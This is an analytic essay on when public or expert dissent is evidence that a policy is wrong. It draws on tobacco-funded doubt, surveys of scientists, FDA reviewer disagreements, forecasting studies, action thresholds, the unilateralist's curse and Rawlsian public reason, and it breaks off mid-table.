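Companies can also pay for dissent. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the best-known case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month they announced in newspapers across the country that they would fund research into smoking and health. For decades afterwards the industry promoted doubt, which a tobacco executive called "our product" in 1969. It paid for studies of other possible causes of disease, publicized scientists who doubted that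 smoking was to blame, and pressed journalists to report both sides.

Tobacco companies had a motive to find and publicise dissenters whether or not cigarettes caused cancer, so a smoker who watched two doctors disagree on television learned very little about whether smoking causes cancer.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that scientists and officials should not try to identify illegitimate dissent and keep it out of public debate. They think that nobody can reliably tell which dissent is illegitimate, and that trying to suppress it may silence honest critics, whom scientists need in order to find their mistakes. It can also make the public more suspicious. They add that people often oppose a policy because they distrust those behind it or do not share its aims, and that discrediting dissenting scientists would not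 change either.

Knowing who paid a critic gives an outsider a reason to discount his opinion, but it does not show that his data are wrong. An outsider who cannot assess the data can ask whether experts with nothing to gain accept them.

### How experts explain their own disagreements

For *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017 about why scientists disagree. They chose climate science because it has large political and economic stakes, and cosmic-ray physics because it has few. The sample included 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts and 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. The non-experts were 697 undergraduates in Dublin and 1,914 alumni of the University at Buffalo. The astrophysicists answered about their own field, and everyone else answered about climate science.

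Participants rated the amount of disagreement from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal), and the importance of each possible cause from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). The table gives some of the average ratings.

| | Climate scientists | Climate policy experts | Undergraduates | Alumni | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of disagreement | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Cause: political ideology | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
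| Cause: financial incentives | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Cause: some are less well informed | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Cause: the right data are hard to get | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Non-experts perceived more disagreement among climate scientists than the scientists did, and blamed it more on politics and money. Beebe and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may arise because the public counts media pundits as experts and climate scientists do not. The astrophysicists reported the most disagreement, but attributed it mainly to complex questions and a lack of data. Heavy disagreement in a field is therefore not a sign that its members are biased.

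The groups also differed in how they responded to dissent. When asked whether disagreement from equally well-informed experts sometimes made them less confident, astrophysicists averaged 4.5 and climate scientists 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The climate scientists' lower score may reflect stubbornness, or it may be reasonable in a field where some of the dissent comes from people with a political or financial motive.

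Experts can understate their disagreements too. American climate experts reported less disagreement than those from other countries (1.0 against 1.4), and Beebe and colleagues think the Americans may have felt pressure to play it down because sceptics could exploit it. How much disagreement experts report also depends on which question they have in mind. Ecologists reported less than atmospheric scientists, perhaps because the ecologists were thinking about whether the planet is warming and the atmospheric scientists about how much it would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

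The survey measured people's beliefs about the causes of disagreement, and scientists have a motive to think well of their own field. The non-experts surveyed were also better educated than the general public. Even so, the non-experts trusted climate scientists, and all four groups asked about climate change tended to agree that the science was settled enough to base policy on.

### Gaps between elites and the public

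Experts may largely agree on a policy that much of the public rejects. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) took 19 questions that the Chicago panel of economists had already answered, reworded some to remove jargon, and put them to a representative sample of Americans. The two groups' answers differed by 35 percentage points, and differences in ideology and personal characteristics explained only part of the gap. The gap was largest on the questions where the economists agreed most and had the most research to draw on.

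Telling people what the economists thought did little to change their views. Sapienza and Zingales think this was because people doubted assumptions hidden in the economists' answers, rather than because they were stubborn. Their clearest example is a carbon tax. According to Sumo (2013), ordinary Americans understood that cutting emissions would cost them money, but would rather pay more for cars than for petrol. Economists generally assume that the revenue from such a tax will eventually return to consumers. The public doubted that the government would spend it as wisely as individuals would, and apparently did not expect to get it back.

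The two groups may therefore have been judging different policies, one with a refund and one without. Economists know more about how a carbon tax affects emissions, but their training gives them much less of an advantage in predicting what a particular government will do with the money.

Political elites are a different case, because many of them are not experts on the policies they influence. In a 2022 study of how far elites differ from the public, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 results from experiments run on both groups, for example to see how new information changed a decision. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of the 162, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

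Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. Depending on the year, the correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. He concluded that many of the gaps come from the kinds of people who become elites rather than from their knowledge of the subject.

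Guntermann and Lenz confirmed that the two groups' opinions were closely correlated, but found the experiments less informative than they seemed. Of the 139 comparisons left after they excluded unsuitable ones, only 28 showed a significant effect on the public. Two groups will appear to respond alike if an experiment influences neither. Where the public did respond, elites' responses differed significantly from the public's in 12 cases. That figure may exaggerate the gap, since selecting cases where one group responded strongly makes differences more likely, but it leaves Kertzer's first finding uncertain.

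The economist Tyler Cowen's conclusion in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) was blunter: elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group, not from their expertise. The correlations do not support so strong a claim, because they would be high even if elites were 20 points more favourable than the public to every policy. If the adjustment included education, it may also have removed some of the effect of knowledge. But the results suggest that when leaders and the public disagree, we should not assume either that the leaders are better informed or that the public has noticed a mistake the leaders missed.

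Elites may also misjudge what the public thinks. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that American foreign policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because of stereotypes. A related study, which its author discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, found that people overestimate how much the public agrees with them on policy. So it is better to poll voters than to rely on a politician's claim that they will never accept a measure.

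### What public opposition is evidence of

Public opposition to a policy is good evidence about the burdens it imposes. People know what they spend on petrol, how far they drive to work and what they would give up if the price rose. Reiss uses an old example in which England specialises in cloth and Portugal in wine, and trade between them increases total production. English winemakers and Portuguese sheep farmers lose their livelihoods. The winners could compensate them but seldom do, and money might not make up for the loss of a trade that people valued. If English winemakers object, economists have a reason to check who will lose and how much, but very little reason to doubt that total production will rise.

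People's opposition is also direct evidence of what they want, provided they understand the proposal. A poll on "a carbon tax" cannot separate people who dislike the tax itself from those who expect the government to keep the money. Asking about a tax with a guaranteed refund would help distinguish them. A headcount can also hide how strongly people feel, and a policy that mildly annoys most voters may matter less than one that ruins a few towns.

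Opposition can be evidence that a policy will fail if the policy needs people's cooperation. If most residents say they will ignore a ban on watering gardens, officials should expect it to save less water than an engineer would estimate by assuming everyone complies. Such statements are imperfect evidence, because people often obey laws they dislike.

Public opposition is usually weak evidence about a policy's technical effects. Most people have not studied how a carbon tax changes emissions, and many rely on the same few news sources or politicians, so a million opponents may represent only a few independent judgements. If most of them would object to any rise in petrol prices, their opposition is almost no evidence about whether the tax would cut emissions cheaply.

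## Whether policies disputed at the time turn out worse

Records of past decisions could show how often people dissent from policies that go well and from policies that go badly. A fair test would have four steps:

1. Choose a large set of decisions without knowing how they turned out, such as every drug a regulator approved over five years.
2. Record how many people objected to each decision at the time, how many did not, and why.
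3. Settle in advance what will count as a bad outcome.
4. Compare how often disputed and undisputed decisions turned out badly.

The comparison would supply a real likelihood ratio in place of an invented one, at least for decisions of that kind.

Even a careful test could mislead. Governments drop or amend some policies because people object to them, so the disputed policies that survive may be better than average. Difficult choices may also attract more dissent. A government choosing between two poor options in a banking crisis will probably face criticism and a disappointing result, even if it chooses the better option. To find out whether dissent is a sign of the wrong choice, researchers would also have to estimate how the alternative would have turned out.

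### Famous fiascos

Historians who write about disasters start from the other end. In *The March of Folly* (1984), Barbara Tuchman examined the Trojans' decision to bring the wooden horse into their city, the Renaissance popes' part in provoking the Reformation, Britain's loss of its American colonies and the United States' war in Vietnam. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, a government's actions had to meet three criteria to count as folly:

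- People at the time saw that the policy was counterproductive.
- A group was responsible for it, not one individual.
- The group persisted although others had suggested alternatives.

Time reported that the policy also had to last more than one political lifetime, a condition she waived for the Trojan horse.

On Tuchman's definition, a policy that nobody criticised at the time cannot be folly, however badly it turned out. Criticism alone is not enough, because the policy must also have been against the government's own interests and meet the other criteria. Because Tuchman required dissent when she chose her cases, its presence in all of them is no evidence that criticised policies tend to fail. Few important policies lack critics. To test whether criticised policies fail more often, we would need to know how many policies succeeded despite similar warnings and how many failed without any.

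The reviewer in The New York Review of Books cites the American Revolution as a success that had plenty of critics. Both loyalists and worried allies warned the revolutionaries against fighting the most powerful nation in the world, and one of those allies, John Dickinson, refused to sign the Declaration of Independence. If the revolutionaries had lost, the reviewer argues, a historian could easily have made the same case against them that Tuchman made against the British.

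### Disagreement about what failed

A fair test also needs a standard of failure, and people disagree about that too. In *Understanding Policy Fiascoes* (1996), the political scientists Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart argue that failure is a judgement about a policy rather than an observable property of it. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late and at about 14 times the original estimate. Someone judging it by its budget would call it a disaster, but it is now one of the most admired buildings in the world.

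People who opposed a policy from the start are more likely to call it a failure afterwards, so disputed policies could end up with worse reputations even if their results were no worse. This is a problem for any test that relies on a policy's later reputation.

Anthony King and Ivor Crewe offer a more usable standard in *The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013). They define a blunder as a case in which a government, largely through its own mistakes, fails to achieve its objectives, achieves them at a wholly disproportionate cost, or causes significant unintended harm. One of their main examples is Britain's poll tax, a flat-rate local tax that the government introduced in 1989 and 1990 and replaced in 1993. Unlike Tuchman's definition, theirs does not mention dissent, so a researcher could use it to test whether blunders had more critics than other policies. The researcher would still have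 to judge what cost is disproportionate, which depends partly on values.

Even people who have seen all the evidence may be unable to tell whether anyone made a mistake. Heesen, Rubin and colleagues (2024), in *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement for post-hoc assessments*, imagine a researcher and a policymaker deciding whether to cull wild horses. Both consider evidence about the damage the horses do to the ecosystem and about how much the public values them. Each takes a weighted average of the two and supports the cull if the result is above 0.5. Suppose, using the figures from one of their simulations, that the ecological evidence supports the cull at 0.7 and the evidence about the public at 0.2. The researcher gives the ecological evidence 90 per cent of the weight, and the policymaker gives it 50 per cent:

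Researcher: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

Policymaker: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The researcher and the policymaker reach opposite conclusions, although neither has misread the evidence. But a policymaker who used the researcher's weights and misread the ecological evidence as 0.48 would also arrive at about 0.45. Someone who knows only their conclusions cannot tell an honest difference in weights from a mistake. Heesen and colleagues therefore want the people involved to make their reasoning public as well as their evidence.

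### Votes on interest rates

Some institutions routinely record dissent. The Bank of England, for example, publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee votes on the interest rate. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that these votes help predict later changes in the rate, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected.

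One can compare the average rate members voted for with the rate the committee adopted. If six members vote for 5 per cent and three vote for 5.25, the average is about 0.08 points above the adopted rate, which suggests that the next change is more likely to be a rise.

A later rise does not show that the committee's earlier decision was wrong. The dissenters may have recognised sooner than their colleagues that the rate was too low. But new figures on prices or wages may also have arrived between the two meetings, in which case 5 per cent could have been right until then. To judge whether the earlier decision was an error, a researcher would have to compare later inflation with the Bank's target and estimate what inflation would have been at the rate the dissenters wanted.

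A unanimous vote is not a reliable sign that a decision was easy. Firrell and Reinold (2021), in *Uncertainty and voting in monetary policy committees*, found that neither the amount of disagreement on the committee nor the number of dissenting votes changed much in periods of high uncertainty. They compare the votes with a model in which each member combines their own reading of the economy with their colleagues' readings, giving more weight to whichever seems more informative. In a model like this, greater uncertainty can increase disagreement by making members' own readings differ more, but it can also reduce disagreement by making each member rely less on their own reading.

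### Economic forecasts

Forecasts are better suited to a fair test, because economists make them every year and anyone can later check how wrong they were. McNees (1994), in the *New England Economic Review*, examined the Blue Chip survey's October forecasts of American output for 1978 to 1992. He found no evidence that the average forecast was less accurate in years when the forecasters disagreed more. The correlation between the range of the forecasts and the error of their average was −0.19, a slight and insignificant tendency in the opposite direction. He also found no significant relationship for five other variables, including unemployment and housing starts.

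The survey's membership changed from year to year, which might have hidden a relationship, so McNees repeated the analysis with 12 forecasters who had predicted all six variables every year. The highest correlation was 0.33, still not close to statistical significance.

This study does measure error, but it covers only 15 years. With so few observations, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. McNees's results count against a strong relationship, but he could easily have missed a modest one.

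McNees points out that agreement differs from certainty. Forecasters may all make the same best guess about the stock market while admitting that they have little idea what it will do, and two stubborn forecasters can make very different predictions and both feel certain.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, tested how closely disagreement among forecasters is related to their uncertainty. They studied 80 regular participants in a quarterly American survey between 1968 and 1981. Each participant gave a best guess and also probabilities for different ranges of growth and inflation, which showed how unsure they were. They made eight comparisons between the spread of the best guesses and the forecasters' average uncertainty. In four of them, forecasters disagreed significantly more when they were less certain, with correlations between 0.54 and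 0.76. The other four correlations, two of them negative, could have been due to chance. Each comparison used only 10 to 13 years of data.

The outcome measured here is how unsure the forecasters felt, not whether they were wrong or changed their minds. The same survey also provides some evidence about error, since the group's average inflation forecast was too low in 38 of 46 cases. The forecasters shared this mistake, so nobody could have detected it by measuring their disagreement.

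Zarnowitz and Lambros also suggest why disagreement might shrink when the future is especially uncertain. Forecasters with little to go on may prefer to stay close to one another and share an error than risk being wrong alone. If this were the main influence, the correlations between disagreement and uncertainty should have been negative, but most were positive.

Later research has mostly found that disagreement is a poor guide to uncertainty. In a model the economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng proposed in 2010, forecasters start with different opinions and then receive the same public information. When that information is hard to interpret, they rely more on their original opinions, so their disagreement reflects those opinions more. The model implies that disagreement is a worse guide to uncertainty in turbulent times.

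Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, examined the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters from 1999 to 2017, which received about 40 replies each quarter. They found that a forecaster's uncertainty had almost no relation to how far their forecast was from the others, before or after the global financial crisis. But they also describe a study by Boero and colleagues of the Bank of England's outside forecasters, in which disagreement and uncertainty rose together at the start of the crisis. Boero and colleagues concluded that only large swings in disagreement are informative.

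### Supreme Court precedents

US Supreme Court justices who disagree with a decision often publish their objections, and a later Court sometimes overrules the decision. Overruling a decision does not prove that it was wrong, so even if decisions that divided the Court were overruled more often, that alone would not show that they were worse.

Spriggs and Hansford (2001), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, give a reason to doubt that overruling shows a decision was wrong. They analysed how long precedents set between 1946 and 1995 lasted before being overruled. The Court was more likely to overrule a precedent when the justices then serving were ideologically further from it. It was also more likely to overrule precedents it had already treated negatively, and less likely to overrule its interpretations of statutes. So the Court may overrule a precedent because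 presidents have appointed justices with different views, whether or not the original decision was a mistake.

The Court may also keep a precedent it considers flawed if people, companies or officials have relied on it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

In 1940, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that schools could expel children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. Three years later it overruled that decision 6–3, after three justices had changed their minds and two new ones had joined them. Most people today would say the Court corrected an error, but they would be relying on their own views of religious freedom and free speech, not on the reversal itself.

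### Drug approvals

Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) come closest to the fair test in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*. For all 174 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2011 and 2015, they recorded whether the agency's reviewers had disagreed about matters such as a drug's safety or which patients should take it. They then checked whether the FDA later added or strengthened a warning, issued a safety communication or withdrew the drug for safety reasons.

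| | Later safety action | No later safety action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagreed | 16 (38 per cent) | 26 (62 per cent) | 42 |
| Reviewers did not disagree | 82 (62 per cent) | 50 (38 per cent) | 132 |

Reviewers had disagreed about 16 per cent of the drugs that later needed a safety action and 34 per cent of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. The odds of a later safety action were therefore about half as high for the disputed drugs as for all the drugs in the sample.

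Eadie and colleagues think disagreement may have led the FDA to take precautions earlier. About 48 per cent of the disputed drugs carried a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, at approval, compared with 31 per cent of the others. A drug that starts with a strong warning may be less likely to need a new one. The sample also leaves out drugs the FDA refused to approve, and reviewers may have disagreed about many of those.

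A later safety action comes closer to measuring error than a change in interest rates does, because it usually means the agency has learned of a risk. But the approval may still have been right, since a drug can be worth having despite a new warning.

The FDA also asks committees of outside experts to vote publicly on some drugs. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA disagreed with the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time, and was more likely to do so when the committee was less united. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. The study measured how often the FDA agreed with its advisers and did not assess whether either was wrong.

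A single drug can make early critics look either right or too cautious. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, committees at first voted against both lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, and dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug. The FDA eventually approved both. Lorcaserin's maker withdrew it from the American market in 2020 after a trial suggested that it might increase the risk of cancer. Doctors now prescribe dapagliflozin for heart failure and kidney disease as well as diabetes.

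### When nobody objects

The psychologist Irving Janis thought that a lack of dissent could be a warning sign. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba and lost to Fidel Castro's forces within three days. President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in private memoranda but said little in the meetings, so the objections raised there understated the opposition. He later regretted his silence.

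Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when many of the same advisers argued over several options for days and Kennedy stayed away from some of their discussions. But Janis, like Tuchman, knew how his cases had ended when he chose them. In 1987 he, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth published a broader study of 19 international crises, which found that worse outcomes tended to follow poorer decision-making, such as ignoring alternatives or failing to examine risks. This gives Janis some support, though dissent is not the same as careful decision-making. Authors who know that a crisis ended badly may also be more inclined to describe the decision-making as careless.

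Critics have also questioned Janis's explanation. In 1992, Tetlock and several colleagues compared historians' accounts of political decisions and found that a group's closeness did not reliably predict groupthink, but faults in its organisation and procedures did. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reviewed newly available records and argued that Kennedy's decision owed more to political calculation than to a desire for harmony among his advisers. Kennedy had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower and worried about seeming weak if he cancelled it. If Kramer is right, Kennedy might have gone ahead even if Schlesinger had spoken up.

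## Deciding while experts disagree

Officials usually have to decide before anyone can tell which experts are right. How much a disagreement should influence them depends on the downsides of each choice and on who is more likely to be right.

### The action threshold

Suppose a town will replace its old dam in a year. If the dam fails before then, the flood will do £100 million of damage. The town could prevent that by strengthening the dam now for £2 million.

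Strengthening the dam costs £2 million whatever happens. Leaving it alone costs nothing if it holds and £100 million if it fails, so the expected cost is £100 million times the probability of failure. If C is the cost of acting, L is the loss that acting would avert and p is the probability of harm, the town should act when:

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives:

p > C / L

C / L is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting. Here it is 2/100, or 2 per cent. If strengthening the dam would prevent only half the damage, L would be £50 million and the threshold would be 4 per cent.

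*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Strengthening a dam that would have held wastes £2 million. Neglecting a dam that then fails costs £98 million more than strengthening it would have. The threshold is the first cost divided by the sum of the two, which is again 2 per cent.

Suppose a town should strengthen its dam only if the chance of failure is above a threshold somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent. Two engineers who put the chance at 5 and 40 per cent should both favour the work, even though their estimates differ eightfold. Engineers who put it at 1 and 3 per cent should disagree about the work, despite their much closer estimates.

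The threshold also depends on values. Suppose most of the damage would be to a woodland, and the council values the loss at only £20 million. The threshold is now 2/20, or 10 per cent, and the engineers who say 5 and 40 per cent should disagree about what to do.

| Engineers' estimates | Loss of £100 million (threshold 2 per cent) | Loss of £20 million (threshold 10 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 40 per cent | Both favour acting | Divided |
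| 1 and 3 per cent | Divided | Both oppose acting |

Disagreement about the probability of harm therefore matters to the choice only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Even then the choice may be clear. Suppose one engineer estimates 0.5 per cent and another 40 per cent, and the council thinks the more worried engineer has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Its own estimate should be 4.45 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40), so it should strengthen the dam. Critics could be right that the dam is probably safe, but that would not be a good case against the work. The council does need a reason to give the worried engineer even a 10 per cent chance, because otherwise anyone could get the dam strengthened by offering a high enough estimate.

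### Buying information and keeping options open

When estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, it may be worth paying to find out more. If the council gives equal weight to the engineers who say 1 and 3 per cent, its estimate is 2 per cent, and either choice has an expected cost of £2 million. Suppose a quick survey would show which engineer is right. If the answer is 1 per cent, the council can leave the dam alone, at an expected cost of £1 million, and if it is 3 per cent, the council can strengthen the dam for £2 million. The average is £1.5 million, compared with £2 million without the survey, so the survey is worth up to £500,000.

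If the engineers say 5 and 40 per cent, they disagree far more, but the survey would not help the council decide, because it would strengthen the dam whatever the result. People who want more research before a decision should therefore be able to name a result that would change the decision.

A trial can also show whether a policy works, so a policy that is too risky to adopt permanently can still be worth trying. Suppose a minimum wage rise is equally likely to do $60 million of good or $100 million of harm a year, and that one year is enough to show which. Over ten years, a permanent rise would have an expected value of −$200 million (half of 600 minus half of 1,000). If the legislature repealed a harmful rise after the first year, the expected value would be +$250 million (half of 600 minus half of 100).

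That calculation assumes repeal would undo the harm. If restaurants close during the trial and never reopen, some of the harm will continue after the repeal. A short trial can also miss slow effects, such as employers replacing staff with machines.

Legislators may find it hard to repeal a law once some people benefit from it. An expiry date makes them decide again, because the law lapses unless they renew it. However, they may not know more by then. In 1994 the United States Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years. Shortly before Congress let the ban lapse, researchers still thought it too early to judge its effect on gun crime, partly because so many magazines from before the ban were still in circulation.

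### When waiting cannot be undone

Waiting can rule out an option, although it often seems cautious because it appears to leave every option open. Suppose the survey of the dam takes four months, and the risk of failure is spread evenly over the year. The town will have run a third of that risk by the time the engineers finish. Even if the true figure for the year was 3 per cent, the chance of failure in the remaining eight months will be only about 2 per cent, which is no longer above the threshold. The survey could not lead the council to strengthen the dam, so waiting for it would amount to deciding against the work.

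Delay does even more damage when the harm grows. If infections double every five days, a government that waits 15 days for a better study will face about eight times as many. It can still impose restrictions then, but it can't undo the infections that occurred while it waited. Closing schools immediately can also do lasting harm, since some children may never catch up after schools reopen. A government should therefore compare what it could undo after acting with what it could undo after waiting.

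Sometimes waiting leaves the options open. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for continuing. The pause set back their research, but they could still do the experiments afterwards.

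### Publishing advisers' disagreements

A government that expects to revise a decision has reason to be open about the arguments against it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers said they were "following the science", and the government at first kept the membership of its scientific advisory group secret. But scientists disagreed, and no scientific finding could settle how to weigh infections against school closures.

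Moore and MacKenzie (2020), in *Policymaking During Crises*, argue that governments should publish disagreements among their expert advisers. If people can see that advisers disagree about face masks, for example, and why, a minister who makes masks compulsory cannot easily blame the experts for an unpopular rule. The minister can also change course more easily later, because the reasons on the other side are already public and a reversal looks less like inconsistency or giving in to pressure.

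Moore and MacKenzie suggest several ways to do this:

- Committees could publish short minority reports. Publishing their full discussions might make advisers less frank.
- Advisers could vote. Committees of the US National Institutes of Health have voted on whether substances cause cancer, which revealed that experts from different disciplines judged the risks differently.
- A permanent committee drawn from many disciplines could debate and vote in public, so that leaders could not simply choose advisers who agreed with them.
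- Rival experts could question one another in front of other experts or the public.

People may stop trusting advisers who disagree in public. Moore and MacKenzie cite a study in which giving people numerical estimates of uncertainty made them more aware of it without appreciably reducing their trust. That is only partly reassuring, because reading a range of figures is different from watching advisers contradict one another. Interested parties can also exploit published dissent, as tobacco companies did. A minority report would be harder to misuse if it gave the number of advisers who supported it and their estimates of the risk. Officials could then check whether the estimates fell on both sides of the level of risk that would justify action.

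### Acting when others hold back

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. He reportedly said that they "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person who underestimated the danger was enough to cause the damage.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most optimistic member decides, so the group acts too often. This happens even if every member is unbiased and wants what is best for everyone.

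Suppose five laboratories have each made the same discovery and must decide whether to publish it. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the opposite. (In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, this is the chance of error when the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.) If N laboratories judge independently and each has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is:

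1 − (1 − p)^N

For five laboratories this comes to 58 per cent, and for twenty it is 97 per cent.

The result reverses when any one laboratory can block publication. The most pessimistic laboratory then decides, and the group publishes too rarely. The table shows the outcomes under three rules if each laboratory also has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a beneficial discovery.

| Rule for five laboratories | A harmful discovery gets out | A beneficial discovery stays secret |
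|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 58 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| The majority decides | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Any one can block publication | 0.01 per cent | 58 per cent |

Bostrom and colleagues compare blocking to the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from an honest mistake about the common good.

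A veto can still be the best rule if harmful discoveries are bad enough. If harmful and beneficial discoveries are equally common, a veto does better than a majority vote when releasing a harmful one is at least 18 times as bad as suppressing a beneficial one. There may be other reasons to let a sceptic decide. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a committee whose members must spend resources to acquire information while a lobbyist pushes for a policy. In that model, letting the most demanding member decide alone makes the committee more likely to adopt good policies and less likely to adopt bad ones than under any other voting rule.

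Other people's reluctance to act is a reason to hold back if they could have acted, have considered the same question independently, and judge about as well as you do. Suppose that publishing a discovery is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and that each of the five laboratories judges correctly 75 per cent of the time. One laboratory favours publication and learns that the other four do not. Its judgement multiplies the odds that publication is beneficial by 3, but each of the others divides them by 3. The odds fall to 1 to 27, a probability of about 4 per cent.

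The laboratory can reason in a similar way even without hearing from the others. Its decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, so it should ask what it would believe if nobody else did. But the others' silence is informative only if it reflects their judgement of the discovery. They may lack money or legal permission, or may never have thought about publishing. They may also all be holding back because they reasoned in this same way, and then the laboratory cannot infer from their silence what each of them thought of the discovery.

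*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how perfectly rational agents would handle this. With 15 laboratories that are each right 75 per cent of the time and an action threshold of 50 per cent, each laboratory that favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. The chance of a harmful discovery being published would then be about 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if every laboratory acted on its own opinion. A majority vote would reduce it to about 2 per cent, so the laboratories would do much better to talk to one another than to guess what the others think.

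People seem to hold back too little. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants often took a risky step for everyone when the expected benefit seemed only slightly positive, even though others might have known more. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome made some of them more cautious, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

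Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to holding back. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that acting without general consent has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse partly corrected a bias towards conformity. A vote could also include people who are unable to act themselves, and many members of the public might have voted for Ellsberg to leak the papers.

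None of this is an argument against a law that a legislature has passed by majority vote, because the most optimistic legislator did not decide alone. But the same problem can arise between countries. If twenty governments can each cool the whole planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere, one country's mistake can affect the other nineteen even if its legislature voted carefully.

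### When reasonable dissent defeats a law

So far disagreement has mattered only as evidence of whether a policy will do more good than harm. Some political philosophers think disagreement can make a law wrong even if the law does more good than harm. This is the best argument for concluding that a policy is wrong because people disagree about it, since it does not assume that informed people would agree about a right policy.

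John Rawls argued that political power is always coercive, and that citizens should use it only for reasons they sincerely believe others may reasonably accept. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, bases a similar requirement on respect for each person as free and equal. Applied to the minimum wage, the argument has four steps:

1. A coercive law is legitimate only if every reasonable member of the public has sufficient reason to accept it.
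2. A minimum wage is a coercive law.
3. Some reasonable people have sufficient reason to prefer having no minimum wage.
4. Therefore a minimum wage is illegitimate, even if it reduces poverty.

An opinion poll cannot establish the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, most theorists ask what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned better, not what they accept now. Opposition that depends on a false rumour or a mistake in logic would not count.

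Rawls and Gaus also differ over which disagreements can defeat a law. Rawls applied his requirement to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, and emphasised reasons that citizens can share. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister, 2011) explains that, on this approach, people may disagree about how to weigh or apply the shared reasons without making a law illegitimate. If two economists both want to reduce poverty but disagree about whether a wage rise would do so, their disagreement does not make the rise illegitimate. Gaus tests laws more narrowly and lets people object for reasons that others do not share, such as religious ones. If a law fails the test, the default is to have no law on the matter.

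Even on Gaus's view, people need not agree about which law is best. Lister describes Gaus's example of four people considering four proposals.

| Person | Proposals better than no law, best first | Proposals worse than no law |
|---|---|---|
| Alf | A, B, C | D |
| Betty | B, A, D | C |
| Charlie | C, A, B, D | None |
| Doris | D, A, B | C |

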